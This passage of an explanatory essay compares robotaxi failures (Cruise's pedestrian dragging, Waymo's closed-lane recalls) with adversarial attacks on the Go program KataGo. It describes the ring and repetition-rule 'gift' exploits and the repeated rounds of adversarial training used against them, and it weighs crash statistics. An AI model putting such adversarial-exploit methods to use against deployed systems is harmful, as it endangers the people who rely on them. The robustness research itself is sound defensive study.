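Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, found that the car drove on because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to get out of traffic after a side impact. A camera on the left of the car had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person or keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

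A careful human driver might also have hit the woman, since the Nissan threw her into the car's path with very little warning. But almost anyone would have stayed still afterwards, realising that she might be under the car even without knowing exactly where she was. The software did not account for that possibility and went on to the next step of its procedure.

This failure resembles KataGo's more than anything in the power cut does. The software misjudged an unusual situation and then followed a plan that would have been sensible if the judgement had been right. The failure also shows that a fallback can fail because of the same error as the driving system it is meant to protect. The pull-over was a safety feature, but it relied on the software's mistaken assessment of the collision.

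California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It later admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. In November 2023 it recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after such collisions instead of pulling over. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

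Staying put after a collision is a sensible default if someone may be under the car, but it could be deadly on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a freeway. Waymo told Markey in 2026 that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, even if no remote agent has confirmed it. Pulling over is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is underneath.

Stopping usually gives people more time to deal with a failure. Most of the stalled cars in San Francisco injured no one directly, and people had minutes or hours to move them, whereas a car that drives into a flood or past a school bus may leave no time to intervene. A car that can stop is therefore much less exposed than a Go program to the consequences of a single misjudgement. But it still has to stop in the right place, and identifying that place requires some of the same ability to interpret the scene that the car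 lacked when it got into trouble.

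## Whether fixes remove strange failures or only the known examples

Operators usually respond to a strange failure by changing the car's software. The change may fix the whole kind of failure or only the examples that prompted it, and it can take months of driving to learn which. Researchers can find out much faster in Go, because they can repair KataGo and train a new opponent against the repaired version. Tseng and colleagues did this with three kinds of repair.

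### Three repairs to KataGo

The most obvious repair is to train a program on the positions it gets wrong. In December 2022 KataGo's developer, Wu, set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online then found other rings of stones that the program misplayed, and Wu added those too, until the share reached a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary, which had once won 97 per cent of its games, could no longer win any.

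When the researchers let the adversary train against a repaired network, its win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent with only a slight variant of its old strategy. The extra training took 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence. Wu kept adding positions, including some from the new attacks, and the researchers kept attacking. The table shows how successive networks fared. The figures can't be read as a trend because KataGo searched to different depths and the attackers had different amounts of training.

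| KataGo network | KataGo's search per move | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 visits | Ring | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 visits | Ring | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 visits | "Gift" | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 visits | Larger, oblong ring | 56% |

The gift attack relies on Go's repetition rule rather than on rings. The rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, since otherwise a game might never end. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo gives away two of its own and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids that capture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. The attack weakens when KataGo searches further, but KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, well below the 512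 in the table.

For the second repair, the researchers put KataGo and an adversary through nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. The adversary then trained until it was winning again or had used up its computing budget. KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so its training included far more attacks than Wu's collection of positions did.

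By the end of the nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against in nearly all their games. The researchers then trained a new adversary, as an outsider with access only to the finished program might. Training it took less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into its opponent. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096. Like the earlier adversaries, the new one won by capturing a ring.

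The third repair was a different network design, the vision transformer. The resulting program won two of three games against Go professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits.

### What the repairs achieved

KataGo did become harder to beat. The original attack had worked at almost any depth of search, whereas the new adversary's attack rarely worked once KataGo searched further ahead. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched at 65,536 visits.

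Over the nine rounds, the researchers also used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to teach KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, so the main obstacle is the computing power needed to find them. A robotaxi company has a similar problem finding flaws. It can often write a fix within weeks of learning about one, but if it discovers flaws through incidents on public roads, other people bear some of the harm.

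A fix is most reliable when an engineer can define the whole class of mistakes exactly. The hand-written rule against passing too early stopped the passing trick completely, because a program can easily check whether the result could still change. There is no comparably simple rule for determining whether a large group of stones will escape capture. Closed lanes are also hard to cover with a rule, because the car must first recognise that some arrangement of cones, signs or vehicles has closed the lane.

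### Why examples of rings were not enough

Self-play rarely produces rings in real danger, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this caused the original flaw. It doesn't fully explain why the repairs failed, because the repaired versions had trained on many rings, but what they learned from one didn't carry over reliably to the next. The attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. For example, one left only a minimal group in the middle, while another stretched the ring into a long shape. People find these differences subtle, and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned a list of dangerous patterns rather than the general idea a person learns, that a surrounded group can die even if it forms a ring.

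Other training methods might work better. A program could train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Researchers have developed a method that approximates unexploitable play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying similar methods in Go. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it. A robotaxi fleet already has something like this defence, because its operator can update every car within days of an incident.

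The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Whether a new adversary would beat the networks of 2026 is an open question.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. Its staff expected freeways to bring different edge cases and mentioned construction and police activity before the launch, according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

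The problem described in Waymo's recall report began in Phoenix. One car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had not recognised the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes where construction was under way, this time by driving between the cones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up" (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day while it looked for the cause.

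Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA on 17 June covering 3,871 vehicles and gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might enter a closed lane because the software rated staying where it was as more dangerous. Better recognition of cones would not be enough to fix the second problem, because the software would also have to weigh the dangers differently.

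Waymo had no remedy in place when it filed. It began updating the cars on 16 June and finished on 29 June, according to the amended report it sent to NHTSA in July. The changes were broad:

- The software recognises freeway roadworks better and gives them more weight against other hazards.
- A car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
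- Waymo identifies planned closures in advance and takes steps to keep its cars out of them.
- Remote staff can give more help if a car enters a closure anyway.

Waymo was clearly trying to fix more than the exact scenes of April and May. Slowing down is a sensible precaution because it reduces the harm if the car recognises a closure too late.

Some cars returned to freeways from 25 June. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that passengers in Phoenix could use the service again from 29 July, after what company officials described as software upgrades, simulation and testing. Waymo credited "advanced scene recognition" and routing for the improvement, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

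The failures came back in the autumn, with Waymo's next recall documents listing eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. On 6 November, Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving, but three more cars drove into coned-off roadworks on 9 November (Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). Waymo added more restrictions over the next two days.

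California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering places where people were working (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to CBS News, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requirement covers kinds of situations rather than a list of past incidents, so it is closer to what Tseng and colleagues tested in Go.

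The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed a recall of its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over failures involving closed lanes. Waymo said the failures arose in "unusual circumstances" and that it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

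### An officer hidden behind traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped before the line. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without the officer's permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause.

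A human driver knows that an officer hidden by a passing lorry is still there, and that an order to stop stands until the officer cancels it. Waymo found that its software had not adequately retained the order while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

This flaw may be easier to fix than the one with closed lanes, because engineers can state the missing rule quite precisely: a stop signal applies until the officer gives a new one or leaves. The rule still needs exceptions, for example if the officer leaves while hidden from the car. Hogan lists other complications in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, such as a person who directs traffic but isn't a police officer, or a diversion that sends a robotaxi onto a freeway it may not use. Hogan expects companies to solve these problems "recall by recall", as they arise.

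### How closely the roadworks resemble the rings

In both Go and freeway driving, similar failures followed the fixes. KataGo learned to resist the known attack and then lost to a variation of it. Waymo's cars drove past ramp signs in April and between cones in May, and they entered closed lanes again after an update meant to address both. People could see that the situations in each case were alike, but the software handled some and failed in others. The school bus recall gives some further support, since most of the incidents NHTSA identified also came after the fix.

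The autumn failures are harder to explain than KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues inspected the new games and saw that most of the successful attacks still used a ring. Waymo has not yet said whether the cars again failed to recognise closures, again gave too much weight to other hazards, or developed a new fault. If the fault was new, the June update may have worked.

The flaw on the freeways appeared without anyone searching for it, unlike the flaws that adversaries found in Go. An adversary could win most of its games against a repaired Go program even if the repair had removed nearly all the failures that would occur in ordinary play. A failure can therefore reappear on the road even after a large improvement.

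The incident counts aren't enough to show how much the cars improved. Waymo's reports list 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars drove the same number of freeway miles in both periods, the rate per mile fell by about 15 per cent. If they drove twice as many in the autumn, it fell by about 58 per cent. The fleet had grown, but we can't work out its freeway mileage from its size. The spring report also mentions other events that it doesn't include in its count.

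All 13 spring incidents also happened on only three dates, probably because cars with the same software met the same roadworks and made the same mistake. They may therefore represent only a few different failures, which makes the comparison with the autumn even less precise. A Los Angeles Times analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). That is good news about the cars in general, but the figure would not include any of the autumn incidents, because none was a crash.

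A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly, and even this can mislead when failures are rare. If a car fails in a proportion p of closures, and a company tests it in n independent closures, then

chance of seeing no failures = (1 − p)^n

If the car fails in one closure in 1,000 and the company tests it in 500, it has about a 61 per cent chance of passing every test. The company would need to test about 3,000 closures to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. A fleet of thousands of cars could encounter the remaining failures within weeks of returning to the road. These figures also depend on the test closures resembling those on real freeways, and an engineer who builds a test from the incidents in May will tend to produce closures like the ones in May.

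A robotaxi company can also keep its cars away from a situation they handle badly, but it may have to stop using many roads to do so. Waymo's narrower limits of 6 November didn't prevent the incidents three days later, and it eventually withdrew from freeways entirely.

### Knowing why a lane is closed

Someone who understands what roadworks are for doesn't need separate training for cones, barrels and patrol cars. The first time Hogan encountered a Californian traffic break, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing "probably isn't looking for a race". Many developers hope to give cars this kind of general knowledge by including models trained on large amounts of text and images.

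NVIDIA, the chipmaker, described one such system in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model receives camera images and the car's recent movement, and writes a short explanation that connects a decision to something in the scene, such as slowing down because a worker has stepped into the lane. A second component then produces the path. NVIDIA trained the model on examples that linked drivers' decisions to their causes in the scene, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations and their agreement with the car's movements.

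On difficult cases, the system planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only a path, which suggests that reasoning helps modestly. The reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37 per cent, so the two had often failed to match before. Correct reasoning does not make a car safer if it describes a lane as closed and then drives into it.

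Waymo's cars already combine a fast system with a slower vision-language model, according to the company's December 2025 description of its design. The freeway failures came later, so including such a model evidently doesn't guarantee that a car will stay out of a closed part of the road. The July 2026 recall report doesn't mention the model, so an outsider can't tell whether it misinterpreted the roadworks, produced its output too late at freeway speed, or produced a correct output that another part of the software outweighed.

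### Tests made of rare scenes

Ordinary driving tests contain too few strange scenes to show whether general knowledge helps. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a dataset that Waymo released that year to address this. Its 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours of driving in total, show situations that arise less than 0.03 per cent of the time, such as construction zones, objects in the road and unusual vehicles. A program has to predict a path using images from eight cameras, information about the car's movement and a general instruction about its route.

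Waymo also changed how such programs are scored. The usual method measures how far the predicted path is from the one the car took, which penalises a program for choosing an equally good alternative. Waymo instead asked people to rate several possible paths from 0 to 10, and it scores each program by how closely its path matches the ones they preferred. A program can therefore score well by either waiting or going around when both are sensible.

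A model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 competition. In *Poutine*, Rowe and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on ordinary and rare driving, then improved it through reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 scenes that people had rated. The model scored 7.99 on the final test. An earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of scenes, almost the same score as the recorded driving.

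This is impressive for a fairly small model that used only cameras, and it suggests that learned drivers aren't helpless in rare situations. But an average of about 8 can include some very bad choices, which matter most for safety. The test also stops once the program has predicted a path, so the program doesn't have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, and nobody in the recording reacts to it. NVIDIA's researchers partly avoided this limitation by also running their model in a simulator, where each action affects what the car encounters next.

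It is also not entirely clear how these models reach their answers. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes, using clear images, damaged images or no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers even when they could not see the scene, apparently by relying on general knowledge and clues in the wording. Newer models are much more capable, so the error rates are out of date, but the experiment shows a risk specific to this remedy. General knowledge can help a car interpret a strange scene, but it can also lead the car to assume the scene is ordinary.

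Simulators can supply many more rare scenes than recordings. Waymo's World Model would let engineers vary a lane closure in thousands of ways by changing the weather, the cones and the position of the workers. But quantity alone may not be enough. Over nine rounds of training, KataGo played a very large number of games against ring attacks and still lost to new ones. Similarly, training on thousands of coned-off lanes may not prepare the software for a patrol car swerving across the road.

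Developers could test for this by keeping whole kinds of scene out of training. They might train a car on closures marked by cones and signs, then test it on closures made by police cars or by a worker with a flag. The important figure would be

generalisation gap = failure rate on the unfamiliar kinds − failure rate on the familiar kinds

If the car rarely failed on familiar kinds of closure, and only slightly more often on unfamiliar ones, that would be good evidence that it had learned what a closure is. Waymo's dataset doesn't measure this, because its training and test recordings come from the same broad categories. The test would become less informative each time the developers used its results to improve the software, because they would gradually become familiar with the test scenes. An independent assessor could avoid this by keeping the scenes secret and replacing them after each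 attempt.

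## Whether average safety or rare failures should decide

A robotaxi could mishandle every unfamiliar lane closure and still hurt far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo (2026) had estimated a 94 per cent reduction over the first 220 million miles.

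### The crash record

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
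| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

With only three crashes in the first row, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent, but luck can't explain a gap that large. The methods come from peer-reviewed journal papers by Waymo's researchers. In one, they compared 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. From that comparison, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions. The improvement has therefore held while the mileage grew almost fivefold.

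The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of them to the police.

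Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same cities, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 per cent. The rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was slightly higher than for human drivers. There were too few crashes with cyclists to show a difference.

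Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their share rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. This weakens claims that driverless cars have milder crashes. It has less effect on the claim that they have fewer crashes, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82 per cent.

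Another problem Jang found in the federal data is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in just seven of them. Teoh and colleagues also relied on such descriptions to decide who hit whom, though human readers may be harder to mislead. When Jang used the points of contact instead, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers the two are equally common, so this part of Waymo's good record doesn't depend on the wording of the reports.

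### How much depends on the human baseline

Waymo estimates human crash rates from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach police records. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction in these crashes would be about 74 per cent.

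The choice of place for the human comparison can matter more. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo compared its San Francisco cars with drivers in Phoenix, the reduction in injury crashes would drop from 90 per cent to 66 per cent. Phil Koopman warned other safety engineers in December 2025 that the human rate is difficult to determine and that companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look safer. Companies should compare their cars with human drivers on matching streets, as Waymo does, though its cars have far fewer injury crashes even in the mismatched comparison.

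Some critics object that the average human-driven car is old, so the comparison mainly shows the value of modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

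The average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a bar. Eric Teoh, the lead author of the IIHS study, agreed in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that these lapses help to explain Waymo's advantage. He said Waymo's cars don't get drunk or distracted and have never run off the road into trees. Waymo has tested its software against a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. But nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The objection is about how good a driverless car ought to be, and it doesn't change the finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers now on the road.

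### Why raw counts mislead

Waymo accounts for 536 of the 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in California's data for 2026. It also drives most of the miles, and the Los Angeles Times found that its crash rate per mile is falling. A growing fleet can have more crashes while becoming safer. For example, if a company doubles its mileage and reduces its crash rate by 30 per cent, it will have 40 per cent more crashes.

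Federal counts are also easy to misread, because Waymo has to report many minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. In 41 per cent of its federally reported collisions, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months. If those were the first six months of 2026, when the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles, the rate was about eight per million miles. That is about four times the national rate for human drivers, but the human rate of about two per million miles counts only crashes reported to the police.

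The units also differ. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Counting crashes for people but crashed cars for Waymo would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as equally good robotaxis. When Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both, the national human rate becomes 3.3 per million miles.

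Researchers can't calculate a comparable rate for other companies because no federal rule requires operators to publish their mileage. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). A passenger in another company's robotaxi can't assume that Waymo's good record applies there.

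### Harm without a collision

These rates leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine for an hour, passes a loading school bus or enters a closed lane, unless the car hits someone or something.

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about harm of this sort. The letter from NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison denied that such scenes were rare edge cases and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that isn't good enough even if the system works as designed.

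Morrison was right to reject the label, because fires and road accidents happen all the time in every large city, and a company can rehearse for them with the local fire department. But the letter gives no counts, so it can't show how often driverless cars obstruct emergency crews or whether human drivers do so less often per mile. It also doesn't name a company, though The Next Web observed in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that the details pointed towards Waymo.

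NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Morrison noted that people who impede emergency crews can be fined or even jailed, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) said it was unclear how the agency would punish a company. The agency was also trying to help the industry grow. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* listed the rules it had simplified and its work on the first national performance standards for automated vehicles.

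Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By a rough comparison, delays and obstructions would have to cause about 55 additional deaths or serious injuries over the same miles to cancel that benefit. Nothing published suggests a number that high, but nobody collects the figures, and doctors may never know whether a patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived sooner. The obstructions therefore probably reduce Waymo's safety benefit without eliminating it.

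### What a record without deaths can prove

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says its cars haven't driven far enough to detect a difference. If a fleet kills r people per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without a death has the same form as a car's chance of passing every test closure:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper limit on its death rate is therefore

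r ≈ 3/n

Human drivers in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher, because at any higher rate there would be a chance of more than 95 per cent of at least one death over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a requirement of 275 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the requirement to 224 million miles.

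Waymo's 271 million miles now fall within this range, but the simple rule no longer applies to them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles stopped at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but figures for human drivers also include blameless people stopped in traffic.

The national death rate is also a poor match for a city taxi service. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, in the areas where Waymo operated, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering Waymo's first 50 million miles without a fatal crash. The absence of deaths through 2024 was therefore weak evidence.

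Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate over n miles is 4.7/n after one fatal crash and 6.3/n after two, or about 1.7 and 2.3 per 100 million miles for Waymo. If the San Francisco crash was the only one, Waymo's rate is below the human rate at that confidence level, but with a second crash the upper limit is slightly above the human rate. Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers, given how few serious-injury crashes they have, but the number of deaths alone can't yet confirm this.

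It takes far more driving to detect a modest improvement. Kalra and Paddock used the formula

n = r₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁)]²

where r₀ is the human death rate and r₁ is the fleet's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. For one that is twice as safe, it is about 1.1 billion. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would reach the smaller figure in roughly four years and the larger one in more than 50.

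Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone. A contributor to the engineers' mailing list pointed out that they were asking how to justify a launch, which is different from judging a fleet that has operated for years. Judging an existing fleet is easier because evidence accumulates, but the public bears the risk while it does. Injuries are also common enough that a change in their rate can be detected much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent reduction in injuries, and Waymo's cars have driven more than that.

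### Many surprises, each of them rare

Two fleets can have the same failure rate but very different prospects of improving it. Koopman has argued for years that these prospects depend on whether failures come from a few fairly common surprises or from a huge number of rare ones. The table shows an invented example in which each fleet drives 100 million miles and engineers then perfectly fix every kind of failure they have seen.

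| | A few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind causes a failure | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Total failures before any fixes | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Failures in 100 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds found and fixed | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
| Total failures after the fixes | Almost none | 0.99 per million miles |

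Both engineering teams did the same amount of work, but the second reduced its failure rate by only 1 per cent. In general, if surprise i causes failures at a rate of rᵢ per mile, the rate that remains after n miles and perfect fixes is

remaining rate = sum over all surprises i of rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ × n)

The exponential is the chance that a surprise has not yet appeared. When rᵢ is tiny, that chance stays close to 1 for a very long time.

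In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects open streets to resemble the second column, with enough rare events to matter a great deal together. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that industry standards concentrate on hazards already identified, which helps little with the rest. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* explains where so many surprises could come from. If a system has 100 parts and any six can interact to cause a new problem, there are up to a trillion combinations. Counting each set of six only once leaves about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix individually.

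The argument is strongest if each fix handles only one kind of surprise. But a car that learned what a lane closure is for could handle thousands of different closures after a single lesson. The evidence that current systems learn this way is mixed, since KataGo's repairs carried over poorly from one ring to the next and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a broad update. Most of Waymo's known failures, however, involve recurring situations, such as school buses, floods, roadworks and emergency scenes. These belong nearer the first column, so there is a good chance of fixing them, even if the fixes have taken longer than Waymo hoped.

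The rare surprises may just be harder to see so far. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, passed on Koopman's warning that very rare events will become visible when companies put many more vehicles on the road. Regulators could therefore usefully track the number of new kinds of failure per million miles. If that number falls as the fleet grows, the engineers are catching up, but if it stays level, the second column is the better description.

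### One driver and a whole fleet

Suppose a strange situation arises once in a million miles on average. Waymo assumes that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so a typical driver has about a 57 per cent chance of encountering it. Waymo's fleet, which now drives about four million miles a week, would encounter it about four times a week, or about 200 times a year. If the cars mishandled it one time in ten, there would be about 20 failures a year, and people would see videos of many of them.

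The fleet would be in no more danger per mile than human drivers, who would also meet the situation about 200 times over the same distance. Almost all of those drivers would be meeting it for the first time, and what one learned would rarely reach the others. Waymo can correct every car after one failure, but until it does, an outside event can trigger the shared flaw in many cars at once.

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each have a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck when a power cut knocks out the traffic lights. If their failures are independent, about ten cars will get stuck in each power cut, and almost never more than 20. If they all share a flaw that only one type of power cut triggers, and that type makes up 1 per cent of power cuts, all 1,000 will get stuck in those and none in the rest. The average is ten cars per power cut in both cases, but a city can tow away ten cars, while 1,000 could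 block its ambulances for hours. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 fell between these two cases, because hundreds of cars depended on the same small group of remote staff.

Shared software also means that a company can make every car worse with one update. The release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses is an example. Koopman told the engineers' mailing list that every software update and every change in the cars' surroundings potentially invalidates previous experience. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few for reliable statistics. That is reasonable for measuring past performance, but a dangerous new version could run for some time before the overall figures showed it.

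The mileage also covers a limited range of conditions. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and includes little or no snow. About half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate. A 95 per cent reduction on warm city streets is a reason to expect good results in another warm city, but it is little evidence of how the cars would perform on a freeway in heavy snow.

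### Lives saved and strange failures

A self-driving car is safer than human drivers if its failures kill fewer people than the human errors it avoids would have, even if those failures look strange. An injury from a drunk driver is no less serious because drunk driving is familiar. Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

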